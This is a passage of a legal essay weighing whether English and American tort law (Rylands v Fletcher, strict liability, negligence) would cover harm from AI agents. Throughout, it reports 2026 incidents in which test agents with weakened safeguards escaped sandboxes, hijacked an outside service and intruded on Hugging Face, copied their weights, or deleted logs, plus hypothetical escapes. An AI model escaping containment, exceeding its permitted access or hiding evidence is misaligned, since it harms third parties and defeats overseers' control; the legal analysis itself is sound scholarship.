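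In *Cambridge Water Company v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), a tannery's small, repeated spills of solvent over a long period had seeped into the groundwater and contaminated a borehole that supplied drinking water. Lord Goff held that a defendant is liable only for harm of a type it could reasonably have foreseen. The defendant can be liable even if it could not have foreseen the escape and took every care to prevent it. The water company lost because nobody at the tannery could have foreseen harm to the borehole when the spills happened. Lord Goff did agree with the water company that the use was "non-natural", calling the storage of large quantities of chemicals an almost classic case, even though the practice was common among tanneries.

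In *Transco*, a water pipe serving 66 council flats leaked unnoticed until the ground was saturated and an embankment collapsed, leaving a high-pressure gas main unsupported. Transco, which owned the main, spent £93,681 making it safe and sued the council, but lost. Lord Bingham said that a claimant must show that the defendant recognised, or ought to have recognised, an "exceptionally high risk" of harm if the thing escaped, "however unlikely an escape may have been thought to be". He also asked whether the use of the land was extraordinary and unusual for its time and place, which he thought a clearer test than Cairns's. The flats' water supply met neither test. Because he treated the rule as part of private nuisance, which protects occupiers of land from interference by their neighbours, he concluded that it covers damage to interests in land but not death or personal injury.

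*Gore v Stannard (trading as Wyvern Tyres)* (2012) restricted the rule further. Mark Stannard kept about 3,000 tyres in and around his workshop in Hereford, some of them stacked along the wall that divided it from Robert Gore's premises. In 2008 an electrical fault started a fire, the tyres caught, and both businesses burned down. UK Human Rights Blog's *Why is the Law of Fire like a student fridge?* (2012) recounts that the trial judge rejected the negligence claim but held Stannard strictly liable. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision. Building Law Monthly's *Spread of fire held not to trigger liability* gives the court's reasons: the tyres weren't exceptionally dangerous, a tyre business was not an unusual use of the land, and in any case the tyres had not escaped. The fire had escaped, but Stannard hadn't brought it onto his land. New Law Journal's *Nuisance* (2012) explains that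 the rule therefore doesn't apply merely because something the defendant brought onto the land started or fed something else that escaped.

Few claimants can meet all these conditions. In 2003, counsel in *Transco* could not find one reported case since the Second World War in which a claimant had won under the rule. Lord Hoffmann concluded that all the intellectual effort judges and writers had put into it had produced very little.

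Scottish law never accepted the rule, and in 1985 a Scottish judge in the House of Lords called the idea that it applied there "a heresy which ought to be extirpated". The High Court of Australia absorbed the rule into negligence in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), after a fire in a cold store ruined a company's frozen vegetables. The majority could find no principle for deciding what was dangerous or non-natural, and they thought most claimants who deserved to win could win in negligence anyway. To compensate, they made negligence stricter for dangerous activities, requiring more care as the danger increases and keeping an occupier who hires a contractor liable for the contractor's carelessness. The rule on contractors would help an Australian claimant in a case like Anthropic's, where an outside company ran the test environment.

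Canadian courts have kept the rule but interpreted it narrowly. In *Smith v Inco* (2011), the Ontario Court of Appeal overturned a $36 million award to homeowners near a nickel refinery. It refused to expand the rule into general strict liability for very hazardous activities.

### When an outsider lets the agent out

Blackburn mentioned two excuses: the claimant's own fault and, perhaps, an act of God, such as a freak flood. Later courts also recognised consent, statutory authority and the act of a stranger. Statutory authority protects a company that takes care when doing something dangerous that an Act of Parliament has authorised, unless the Act provides otherwise. A law that authorised particular laboratories to test dangerous models could therefore remove their strict liability by accident.

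Act of a stranger is the defence that matters most for AI. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), somebody blocked a washbasin on the top floor of a building and left the tap running, and the water ruined a shop's stock below. The occupier of the top floor was not liable. In *Perry v Kendricks Transport* (1956), a boy threw a lit match into the petrol tank of a disused coach, and another child suffered burns. The coach's owners were not liable either.

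The defence fails if the defendant should have foreseen what the stranger would do and guarded against it. In a 1936 appeal from Alberta, a gas company had to pay for a hotel that burned down after the city's sewer works had damaged a gas main. The company should have known about the works and checked its pipe.

If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights, or a hacker disables a sandbox and lets a running agent out, the outsider is clearly a stranger. But AI companies pay security teams to prevent such attacks, so they can hardly call them unforeseeable. The case would therefore depend on whether the security was good enough, which is the question a court would ask in negligence. A developer with excellent security would win, and anyone harmed by the stolen model would have to seek compensation from the foreign intelligence service instead.

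Lord Hoffmann thought this defence made little sense if the purpose of the rule is to make an enterprise pay for the risks it creates. When a vandal opens a sluice, the flood is still a result of the decision to store water there. Harm done with a stolen model is likewise a result of the developer's decision to build and keep something worth stealing.

Employees and contractors do not count as strangers while they are doing the work the defendant gave them. An engineer who copies the weights to sell them is harder to classify, because the company gave the engineer access but did not want the theft. The AI agents can't be strangers, because they are the dangerous thing the defendant had to keep in.

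In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI might instead try to blame outsiders whose systems were insecure. Willison (2026) quotes the technology chief of Modal, a cloud company, as saying that a customer had published a service on which anyone on the internet could run code, and that the agent had used it. Blaming the customer would not help OpenAI much, because the customer did nothing to let the agents out. The agents could reach the service only because they already had internet access.

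### Hugging Face's claim, condition by condition

The UK Human Rights Blog discusses a hypothetical claim by an English Hugging Face against an English OpenAI. The requirement of land is not a large obstacle, because the occupier of a data centre occupies land just as the occupier of any other building does. A developer that rents machines in another company's data centre could object that it occupies no land. But Lord Cranworth treated the site of the reservoir as Rylands's land for the purposes of the case, without deciding who owned it. And in 1914 a court applied the rule to a company whose high-pressure water mains burst under public streets. A defendant's control over the place where it keeps the thing probably matters more than whether it owns that place.

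The danger condition also favours Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to its internal research model, which it describes as highly capable. The UK Human Rights Blog thinks that an agent able to conspire with others is certainly likely to do mischief if it escapes. OpenAI's case, as the blog understands it, is that it underestimated its models' hacking abilities. Under Lord Bingham's test, that helps only if the underestimate was reasonable, which is hard to maintain when OpenAI was testing the models for those abilities. OpenAI could more plausibly argue that the risk was not exceptional, because the agents did far less damage in July than things that have met the standard, such as explosives and a 500,000-ton tip of mining waste above a valley. But the test concerns the harm that an escape could do, so the limited damage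 in July is not conclusive.

Running tens of thousands of agents with weakened safeguards to test how well they attack software is an extraordinary use of a building in 2026, but it may become ordinary. Lord Walker observed in *Transco* that courts first saw the motor car as a dangerous innovation and later as a basic necessity. Even if testing agents this way becomes standard in the AI industry, Lord Goff's remark about tanneries suggests that it could still count as a non-natural use.

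Lord Hoffmann suggested another test for whether a use is non-natural: whether the victim could reasonably have insured against the damage. Lord Justice Ward drew a similar lesson from the tyre fire, quoted in Mondaq's *Wheels on fire*: "make sure you have insurance cover for losses occasioned by fire on your premises." On this approach, OpenAI could reply that a company which hosts other people's software should carry insurance against intrusions. In *Transco*, Lord Hobhouse rejected this reasoning. He pointed out that insurance costs money and that some risks can't be insured at a price the victim can afford, so the person who creates the risk should pay to insure it. His view seems better for a new risk, because a victim can't easily buy cover for something insurers have only recently learned about.

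Foreseeability is probably the easiest condition to meet. The blog emphasises that only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, not the mechanism. It is therefore no defence that Rylands did not know about the tunnels under his reservoir, or that OpenAI did not know about the flaw through which its agents got out. The harm here is intrusion into other people's computers, which anyone would expect from a hacking agent that reaches the internet.

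The escape requirement is a serious obstacle to the claim. The models never left OpenAI's machines, and only their commands and scripts got out. The agents had produced these on OpenAI's land, much as a fire started in Stannard's workshop, so OpenAI had not brought them there.

Hugging Face could answer that the dangerous thing is the running agent, including what it sends, and not the file of weights. In *National Telephone v Baker* (1893), a court accepted that the rule covered something as intangible as electric current, which had leaked from a tramway into the ground and disrupted a telephone company's lines. (The telephone company still lost, because the tramway had statutory authority.) In a 1918 case, a man recovered damages for injuries from rock that blasting had thrown out of a quarry, although the quarry company had brought in only the explosives. Both decisions are old, and Lord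 Bingham thought the second inconsistent with the modern rule because it allowed damages for personal injury. After *Stannard*, a trial judge would probably side with OpenAI, although nobody has tested the point on software.

Even if Hugging Face won on escape, it would almost certainly lose on the kind of harm. Its repositories, credentials and datasets are not land, and an intruder who reads them does not interfere with anyone's enjoyment of a building. The closest precedent is *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), in which the court assumed that a cattle virus had escaped from a laboratory. The authorities closed nearby markets, and two auctioneering firms sued for their lost business. Their *Rylands* claim failed because they had no interest in any land the virus had reached. A company that lost income while Hugging Face rebuilt its systems would be in the same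 position.

*Transco* gives limited support for recovering clean-up costs. The gas main never broke, and Transco spent the money to prevent damage. Lord Hoffmann was willing to assume that Transco could have recovered this expense if damage to the pipe would have given it a claim. Hugging Face's rebuilding costs were similar, but to recover them on this basis it would need a claim for the damage it was trying to prevent, and the land requirement rules that out.

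### An agent that copies its weights elsewhere

A self-propagating agent fits the rule much better. In the earlier example, an agent copies its weights to a university's computers and from there turns off the cooling in a vaccine warehouse. A complete copy of the dangerous thing has left the developer's premises. It shouldn't matter that the original stayed behind, just as it doesn't matter that a leaking reservoir still holds some water. The victim doesn't have to be next door either, since other land lay between Rylands's reservoir and Fletcher's mine.

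The warehouse owner's harm also supports a better claim than Hugging Face's, because the owner occupies the building and could no longer use it as a cold store. Courts in nuisance cases have let occupiers recover for goods damaged on their land, so the claim could extend to the vaccines. The developer would argue that the copy got into the university and only its commands reached the warehouse. That argument is weaker here than in the July case, because the weights have plainly left the developer's control and the damage resulted from that. As under the animal rule, the university is unlikely to be liable unless it starts using the copy.

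Developers would be sure to cite a passage in *Cambridge Water*. The solvent was still seeping out of the ground under the tannery at the time of the trial, and by then everyone knew that it could spoil drinking water. One argument was that the tannery should at least pay for damage from then on. Lord Goff rejected it because the solvent had passed beyond the tannery's control and its owners could not have foreseen the harm when they spilled it. In those circumstances, he would not impose any greater liability than negligence does.

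An escaped copy is just as far beyond recall as the tannery's solvent, but Lord Goff's reasoning depended on what the tannery could have known at the start. That reasoning can't protect a developer that kept a model it knew was good at hacking. It could protect a developer whose model looked harmless when a copy escaped but proved dangerous two years later, once someone had built better tools for it.

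The rule does not apply to a developer that publishes a model's weights, because publication is an intentional release, not an escape. In 1985 a judge refused to apply *Rylands* for the same reason after police deliberately fired a canister of CS gas into a gunsmith's shop.

### Whether judges should extend the rule

To cover most harm from escaped agents, judges would have to count commands sent over a network as an escape and protect data and businesses as well as land. The best argument for doing so is that the reasons behind the rule apply to AI at least as well as to reservoirs. Lord Hobhouse explained in *Transco* that the person who creates a risk should bear it because he has control over it and his neighbour has none. In 1866 the people whom a dangerous enterprise could ruin without warning mostly lived nearby, but now they include anyone with a computer on the same network.

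Another reason for a broader rule, according to the UK Human Rights Blog, is that AI systems are opaque, so a claimant may be unable to show what went wrong or whether it amounted to negligence. Lord Walker had similarly thought, in discussing *Burnie*, that it may be fairer to make a powerful company prove a defence than to make its victim prove a breach, even where the victim could win in negligence.

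The best argument against extending the rule is that judges should leave the task to Parliament. Lord Goff preferred Parliament to impose strict liability for high-risk operations, because a statute can identify the activities and set exact limits, so that people know when they could be liable. He also noted that the Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, had expressed serious misgivings in 1970 about any general test for "ultra-hazardous" activities. He reasoned that if the Commission would not recommend such a test even to Parliament, judges should be even more reluctant to adopt one. *Read* and *Transco* are also obstacles, because a lower court could not drop the requirements of escape from land and damage to land. If the Supreme Court dropped both, little of the existing rule would be left to extend.

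The blog predicts that the courts will leave the rule unchanged. It argues that most of the reported incidents could support a negligence claim, so judges will see no need to be creative, and that trespass to goods (wrongful interference with someone's belongings) may fill the gaps. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which is backed by the Ministry of Justice, took a similar view in July 2026. It concluded that English law could largely deal with AI harm without a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Taskforce expects judges to adapt existing doctrines incrementally and by analogy. A small step by analogy might bring a copied model within *Rylands*, but it would not bring in Hugging Face's data.

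The blog's view is convincing as a prediction, but weaker as an argument about what the law should be. The blog accepts that OpenAI may not have been negligent in July, if the flaw was not reasonably evident. If so, the negligence claims open to other victims would not help Hugging Face. American courts developed Rylands v Fletcher into a general doctrine of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, so Blackburn's judgment did not compel the English restrictions.

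Section 209 of the Water Industry Act 1991 is an existing statutory alternative to the rule in Rylands v Fletcher. It makes a water company liable for loss or damage from an escape of water from its pipes, "however caused". The section makes no exception for vandals or storms, and it applies whether or not the pipe was an unusual use of land. It excludes some claimants, such as public gas suppliers, who have to insure themselves. A similar section for AI agents could expressly cover data and clean-up costs, and it could keep a developer liable when a thief releases the agent.

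## Treating frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity

American courts adopted the idea behind *Rylands* but left out most of the conditions that English judges added later. Their version applies to any abnormally dangerous activity, wherever it takes place. The claimant needs no interest in land, and it would not matter that OpenAI's models stayed on its machines in July 2026 while only their commands left. A judge decides whether an activity qualifies, and courts have so far included blasting, storing explosives and handling nuclear material. Some American scholars want to add frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

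### The two tests

Judges have two versions of the test to choose from, both from the American Law Institute. Most use section 520 of the second *Restatement*, published in 1977, according to Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*. It lists six factors:

- whether there is a high degree of risk of some harm to other people, their land or their belongings
- how likely it is that the harm will be great
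- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how far the activity falls outside common usage
- how unsuitable the activity is for the place where the defendant carries it on
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

A claimant does not need all six factors, but one alone is not enough. Courts usually start with the third, because if reasonable care makes an activity safe, negligence law can deal with it. The court looks at the risk that remains after the defendant has taken every reasonable precaution, even if some other conceivable precaution could remove it.

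Section 20 of the third *Restatement*, published in 2010, replaces the six factors with two conditions, and the claimant must meet both. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. "Everyone" includes the potential victims, so a danger they could avoid by ordinary precautions counts for less. A risk can be highly significant because harm is likely or because it would be enormous.

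Under either version, strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened the mother mink on a ranch more than two miles away, and they killed their young. The Supreme Court of Washington refused to impose strict liability because people fear blasting for its flying rock and shock waves, not for its effect on mink.

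### How courts have sorted activities

Blasting passes both tests easily. Debris can fly somewhere unexpected even when the crew lays the charges carefully, and few people use dynamite, though many people benefit from the roads and tunnels it helps to build.

Crop dusting is a closer case. In *Langan v. Valicopters* (1977), a helicopter spraying a farm in Washington let pesticide drift onto the neighbours' organic crops, which lost their certification. The court applied the six factors and imposed strict liability. It accepted that spraying was widespread in the valley but found that it was not in common usage, because only about 287 aircraft did the work. Courts in some other states apply negligence to crop dusting.

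The leading case against strict liability is *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990). American Cyanamid had loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, into a railway tank car, which began to leak at a yard near Chicago. The authorities evacuated about 3,000 people. The railway company that ran the yard had to spend $981,022.75 on decontamination, and it sued the shipper. Judge Richard Posner, writing for a federal appeals court, rejected strict liability because the leak resulted from careless maintenance or inspection of the car, not from the chemical corroding the tank, and ordinary care would have prevented it. He added that sending such cargo around cities would have meant longer journeys, perhaps on worse track. Posner also wrote that abnormal dangerousness is "a property not of substances, but of activities", so showing that acrylonitrile is dangerous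 was not enough.

Under these cases, a claimant in an AI case must identify the activity that caused the harm and show that it would have put strangers in serious danger even if done carefully.

### The case for adding frontier AI

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that courts recognise both the training and the deployment of advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. Weil thinks frontier AI clearly meets the common-usage condition, because very few organisations have the computing resources to train and run these models. The other condition, that the risk remains highly significant even with reasonable care, is contested. Weil thinks reasonable care may not sufficiently reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse, or of a model pursuing goals its developer never intended. Weil's wider plan also relies on punitive damages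 after near-catastrophes, the subject of AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024).

No court has classified a software project as an abnormally dangerous activity, and Weil concedes that a mechanical application of the doctrine would probably not do so. Weil argues that the category exists to make people pay for serious dangers that care can't remove, and that this reason applies to frontier AI whether or not the danger comes from software. In October 2026, after the summer's escapes, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) still called for changes in the law.

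Henson, a law professor, starts by arguing that AI designers often can't predict what their systems will do or explain how they reach their results, which she compares to the early years of nuclear power. But her test case is hospital software that chose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. It passed over many Black patients because the health system had historically spent less on them. Researchers told the manufacturer, and together they found a change that cut the bias by 84%. Henson treats the other 16% as risk that reasonable care could not eliminate, and counts three of the six factors in favour of strict liability. The example is weak for her purpose, because one correction removed most of the bias, so care seems to work rather well.

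Henson would also rewrite the test for AI. She would drop the common usage and place factors and add one for harm that was impossible to foresee even with reasonable care. A court could impose strict liability on that factor alone. This would weaken the case for strict liability for escaped agents, because since July 2026 every developer can foresee that a hacking agent might get out and break into someone's computers. Blasters are strictly liable even though they have always known that blasting can throw rocks. The third *Restatement* requires the risk to be foreseeable, which makes more sense here because developers know what kind of harm to expect without knowing how the next agent will get out.

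### What the 2026 escapes show about care

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026), who teaches at Duke Law School, applied the doctrine to the July incident within days of OpenAI's disclosure. "Ultrahazardous" is an older word for abnormally dangerous. Porcaro calls the incident a perfect example, citing the few safeguards and OpenAI's delay in noticing.

Those facts would better support a negligence claim. If more safeguards or quicker detection would have prevented the harm, the incident resembles the leaking tank car. The Anthropic and Meta escapes resemble it even more, because somebody could have checked the configuration.

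The best evidence for Porcaro's conclusion is the previously unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents used to escape. A developer can reduce the number of such flaws, but it can't count on finding them all before an agent finds one, especially when the test measures how well the agent finds them. But OpenAI had resumed testing after catching agents in control of the same software service, so nobody can say whether the agents would have escaped from a more cautious developer.

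Anthropic's six break-ins in 141,006 test runs give a rough rate of one in 23,500. If a very careful developer cut that rate to one in a million but ran ten million tests a year, it should still expect about ten break-ins a year. This calculation is flawed, however, because test runs are not independent. The same misunderstanding caused all six of Anthropic's break-ins, and clearing it up would have prevented them all.

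The developer in the earlier vaccine warehouse example took reasonable care and still had a 2% chance of an escape each year, so the example isolates the leftover risk better than any real incident so far. If ten equally careful developers each ran an independent 2% annual risk for ten years, the chance of at least one escape would be about 87%.

A judge could accept all this and still doubt that the risk is "highly significant". An escape in the example does $20 million of damage on average, which is serious but far less than a nuclear accident could do. None of the escapes reported in 2026 physically injured anyone. Weil's case therefore depends on persuading the judge that some escapes would be far worse than any yet seen. Congress acted on that sort of forecast in 1966, thirteen years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, when it provided for nuclear operators to give up their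 usual defences after an extraordinary accident. But Congress can hear from many experts and choose its own level of caution, while a trial judge has to decide on the evidence that two parties bring.

The behaviour of potential victims also matters under the third *Restatement*. OpenAI could argue that the risk would be much smaller if everyone secured their systems properly. This argument has some merit, but ordinary care by a victim does not include fixing flaws that nobody has discovered.

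### Training, testing and selling access

"Developing AI" is too broad to be the activity classed as abnormally dangerous. It includes training a model, testing it and selling access to it, and each of these poses a different danger to strangers.

Training alone is hard to call dangerous, because adjusting the numbers that make up a model does not affect anyone outside. The exception is training in which agents attempt tasks on working computers, since an agent could escape from it much as it could from a test. Otherwise, the danger comes later, from how people use the finished model, or from theft.

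American law is harsher than *Rylands* on owners whose dangerous property is stolen. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives store near Anchorage to hide what they had taken, and damaged buildings up to two miles away. The Supreme Court of Alaska held the owners strictly liable because deliberate explosions at such stores were not unusual enough to excuse them. A developer whose stolen model attacks a hospital would have a better defence, since the thief would have taken the model away and chosen the target. The developer could cite *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013), in which a man had shot a woman with his parents' gun. The Supreme Court of North Carolina said merely possessing something legal but dangerous does not make the owner automatically liable when another person takes it and commits a crime.

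Internal testing with reduced safeguards is the strongest candidate for treatment as an abnormally dangerous activity. The developer deliberately removes some of the precautions that protect outsiders and has the agent try to break into systems. There can be good reasons to do this, as there are for blasting. A developer can't learn what an agent is able to do from a test that holds it back, and a developer that doesn't know its agent's abilities may release something more dangerous.

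The best counter-argument is that a developer could test on machines with no connection to any outside network. If this is affordable and nearly always works, reasonable care requires it, and the remaining risk is too small for strict liability. If it is too expensive or prevents the test from measuring anything useful, the remaining risk is the kind the doctrine covers. The second *Restatement*'s factor about place, which Henson would delete, could be useful here, because a test on an isolated network is like a blast in an empty desert, which is less dangerous than the same blast in a city.

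Selling access ordinarily looks the least dangerous of the three, because the developer keeps its safeguards on and most customers want help with writing or code. A customer's agent can still do harm, and some customers will get around the safeguards. But a claimant would have to show that a highly significant risk of physical harm remains across the whole business, most of which is harmless.

### Whether a developer is only a seller

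Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the most detailed doctrinal case against Weil and Henson. Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School and defends negligence as the main rule for AI, first notes that courts have generally refused to impose this kind of strict liability on people who sell or distribute dangerous things rather than use them. The third *Restatement*'s commentary treats gun sales the same way, because the danger lies in how buyers misuse the guns. In 1985, in a case against a handgun maker, the Supreme Court of Oregon likewise said that the danger must be inherent in the activity and not come from improper use.

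This objection doesn't apply when the developer is running the agent. OpenAI was selling nothing in the July tests, so it was like a company blasting with dynamite rather than one making it. Ramakrishnan allows for this distinction by limiting the objection to sellers and distributors. The article also warns that models a company uses internally could cause serious harm, and mentions the first known escape of such a model.

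Selling access falls somewhere between the two. In *City of Bloomington v. Westinghouse* (1989), a federal appeals court held that Monsanto was not strictly liable when toxic chemicals it had sold to Westinghouse polluted the city's sewage works and landfills. The harm came from how Westinghouse disposed of the chemicals, and Monsanto had no control over that. A developer that sells access keeps the model on machines it controls. It handles every request and can refuse one or cut the customer off, whereas a gun maker has no such power over a gun it has sold.

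A developer's control over the model still doesn't make everything a customer does with it the developer's activity. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and empties somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. Teaching people to program is not abnormally dangerous. The case for strict liability is stronger when the customer asked for something innocent and the agent broke into a stranger's system on its own, because the customer did not misuse anything.

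The seller objection is strongest against claims over open-weight models. A developer gives up control of a model when it publishes the weights, and everyone who downloads a copy becomes a user in their own right. The animal rule and *Rylands* do not make the developer strictly liable either, so holding it strictly liable would probably require a statute.

### Whether testing hacking agents is common

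The next objection is that under the third *Restatement*, an activity in common usage can't be abnormally dangerous, however risky it is. Ramakrishnan expects highly dangerous capabilities to spread as more companies, including foreign ones, learn to build models that have them, and notes that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in April 2026 that open models from China would match Anthropic's newest model at hacking within a year and a half. Once that happens, it will be harder to argue that developing such models is uncommon.

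Weil's reply about computing resources is not enough on its own. The commentary to the third *Restatement* treats supplying electricity as common usage even where one company supplies a whole town, because the wires reach nearly every home. Power stations are expensive, and few companies own one. Chatbots reach people in much the same way, so a court could easily find that selling access to them is common usage, even though only a handful of companies do it.

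But not everything an AI company does is common. Washington's Supreme Court faced a similar argument in *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), where a trailer full of petrol broke away from a lorry and a 17-year-old driver died when it exploded. Driving is common, and almost every car carries petrol. The court still imposed strict liability for hauling petrol in bulk, because the quantity made it far more dangerous. It added that such an explosion tends to destroy the evidence a claimant would need to prove negligence. An AI agent that deletes its own logs could also destroy that evidence.

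Testing an unreleased hacking agent is a different activity from using a chatbot, much as driving a petrol tanker is different from driving a family car. The second *Restatement* defines common usage as what is customary for "the great mass of mankind" or for many people in the community. Only a few developers, contractors and government institutes run these tests, far fewer than the 287 aircraft in *Langan*. The purpose of the condition also supports the conclusion that this testing is not in common usage. The third *Restatement*'s commentary, which Henson quotes, explains that people tend to accept familiar risks and worry about new ones, and that the law should respect this. People who use a chatbot every day have in some sense accepted its risks, but very few of them had heard of ExploitGym before July.

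Running tens of thousands of copies of a model with safeguards off, on tasks that involve breaking into software, is not common, even though the model itself may be. OpenAI could point out that some of the July agents ran on a model it also released to the public, but under Posner's distinction between substances and activities, the test applies to the activity rather than the model. OpenAI also mainly blames the other, unreleased model.

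The position could change if companies everywhere start using hacking agents to check their own networks. Even then, a court could distinguish a routine check from a test designed to find the limits of a new model. Blasting is routine in the construction industry, but courts still treat it as abnormally dangerous because hardly anyone outside the industry does it.

Henson would avoid the argument by dropping the condition for AI. She reasons that people often don't know when a company is using AI on them, so they can't have accepted the risk. This is convincing for hidden hospital software but not for chatbots, which people choose to use. She also notes that the second *Restatement* makes aircraft operators strictly liable for damage on the ground, even though flying is common.

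### Whether usefulness is a defence

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts see AI as socially useful.

This objection fits the sixth factor in the second *Restatement*, which weighs an activity's dangers against its value to the community. The two conditions in the third *Restatement* do not mention value, and some courts had already stopped counting it. In *Koos v. Roth* (1982), a fire that a farmer had set to clear a field spread to a neighbour's land. Field burning was valuable to Oregon's grass-seed industry, but the state's Supreme Court thought this was a reason to allow the practice, not to make the neighbour pay for it. Blasters are also strictly liable for the harm they cause, even though blasting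 is useful.

Calo's view is more persuasive as a prediction. Most courts still use the six factors, and judges have added few activities to the list in recent decades. A judge who is unsure whether the risk is great enough may well let the value of AI settle the matter. The claimant's best response is to define the activity narrowly, because it is easier to say that society needs AI than that it needs one particular test run with the safeguards off. (The outside benefits of AI raise a larger question about incentives, which comes later.)

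### Where a dangerous capability begins

Weil and Henson could fall back on a narrower rule that applies strict liability only to models with abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan replies that nobody can say which capabilities count. Suppose the rule covers a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself, killing thousands of people or causing billions of dollars in damage. It is harder to say whether the rule should also cover a model that can only find weaknesses in sophisticated code, or one that can only find them in simple code. These capabilities differ in how much risk they create and in how strong a reason a developer needs to release a model that has them. To decide which models the rule covers, a court would have to weigh those risks against those reasons, which courts already do openly under negligence law.

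The objection is a good one against a rule about capabilities, but weaker against a rule about activities, which is what the doctrine has always been. The court in *Siegler* could distinguish a petrol tanker from a family car without an exact number of gallons at which petrol becomes abnormally dangerous. A court could likewise ask whether the developer had set an agent to attack software, whether the developer had reduced the safeguards, and whether the test machines had any route to the internet. A court should be able to answer these questions from the developer's records. Some cases would remain borderline, such as an agent that hacked something as a shortcut when nobody had asked it to.

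In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) also think that AI is too varied for a single rule. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or a special statute, depending on the use and the type of harm. They consider it an open question whether tort law can manage such variety within what seems to be one subject.

### What a successful claim would cover

Suppose Hugging Face persuaded an American judge that the July test was abnormally dangerous. The risk of intrusion into other people's computers is what makes such a test dangerous, so Hugging Face, unlike the mink ranchers, would have suffered the expected kind of harm. But it still could not recover most of its losses, because the doctrine is limited to physical harm. Henson would keep that limit. Porcaro admits that it is a difficulty and hopes courts will extend the doctrine, particularly where an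 attack on computers has physical effects.

*Indiana Harbor Belt* shows that a claim of this kind can be for cleanup costs, but in that case a toxic chemical had soaked into the ground. Hugging Face, unlike the owner of the vaccine warehouse, would have to argue that an agent's leftover code contaminates a server in the same sense.

The physical limit also creates a tension in Weil's argument. The more the case for strict liability depends on the risk of mass death, the more easily a developer can argue that a smaller accident is not the kind of harm that justified the rule. The warehouse owner's claim should survive that argument because the loss is a small example of the same danger, in which an agent acts against its operator's wishes and nobody stops it in time. The argument would defeat a strict liability claim by someone who relied on a chatbot's mistaken advice about a boiler.

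Judges may soon have more guidance. In 2024, the American Law Institute began a project to draft principles on liability for AI, led by Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ramakrishnan. One of these two drafters is the leading critic of strict liability for frontier AI. According to the Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the project will concentrate on bodily injury and property damage. That focus leaves out most of what happened to Hugging Face.

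### Making the decision by statute

A legislature can ignore the doctrinal obstacles, as Ramakrishnan acknowledges. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. Its findings echo the common-law test by describing frontier AI as an activity with a high degree of risk of grave harm. The bill makes frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm that their models cause, and leaves negligence and other existing claims in place.

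The summary, Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), gives the bill's thresholds for catastrophic harm: at least 100 people killed, at least 500 seriously injured, significant disruption to critical infrastructure, or at least $1 billion of property damage, in one event or over any twelve months. The bill covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and are powerful enough to cause such harm. It deals with the seller objection by including models that customers run, and it covers foreseeable catastrophes from open-weight models for five years after release.

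The bill classifies the activity by the harm that results, whereas a common-law court asks how dangerous the activity was before anything went wrong. The bill's approach avoids arguments about common usage and about where a dangerous capability begins. However, a developer whose agent causes $990 million of property damage is not strictly liable under the bill, while one whose agent causes slightly more could owe the whole amount. The bill's training threshold probably excludes the smaller open-weight models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests, since they took far less computing power to train.

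None of the escapes disclosed in 2026 comes close to meeting the bill's definition of catastrophic harm. The warehouse owner's $2 million loss is one five-hundredth of the property threshold, so the owner would still have to prove negligence or persuade a judge to extend the common law.

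## The case for negligence instead of strict liability

The warehouse owner may not need strict liability if judges make carelessness easier to prove. Ramakrishnan makes the fullest argument for this approach. Negligence law already applies to every way an agent can escape, whether the developer tests it poorly, secures its weights poorly or publishes them carelessly. The claimant doesn't need an interest in land, and the claim doesn't depend on how common the activity is. A court can also weigh a model's benefits, which it can't do under strict liability.

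Ramakrishnan accepts that victims may struggle under existing law to prove what a developer did wrong, and that the law doesn't cover most financial losses. He proposes a reform for each problem and thinks judges could make both without waiting for a legislature.

### How a court decides whether a developer was careless

To prove breach, the claimant has to name a precaution that was worth its cost, given the risks people could foresee at the time.

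The most promising precaution in the July incident may be one that OpenAI already had. OpenAI states in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. Blocking the agents would have spoiled the test, but a monitor that only watched them and alerted a human should not have lowered their scores. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor interviewed in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), thinks OpenAI should have reassessed the risk as the test went on and the agents gained new abilities, instead of relying on a judgment made at the start.

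OpenAI has since promised to restrict network access in its tests and to alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem, according to CyberScoop. American courts do not normally let a claimant use later improvements to prove earlier negligence, because that would discourage companies from improving. Courts may allow the evidence if the company argues that the precaution was not feasible.

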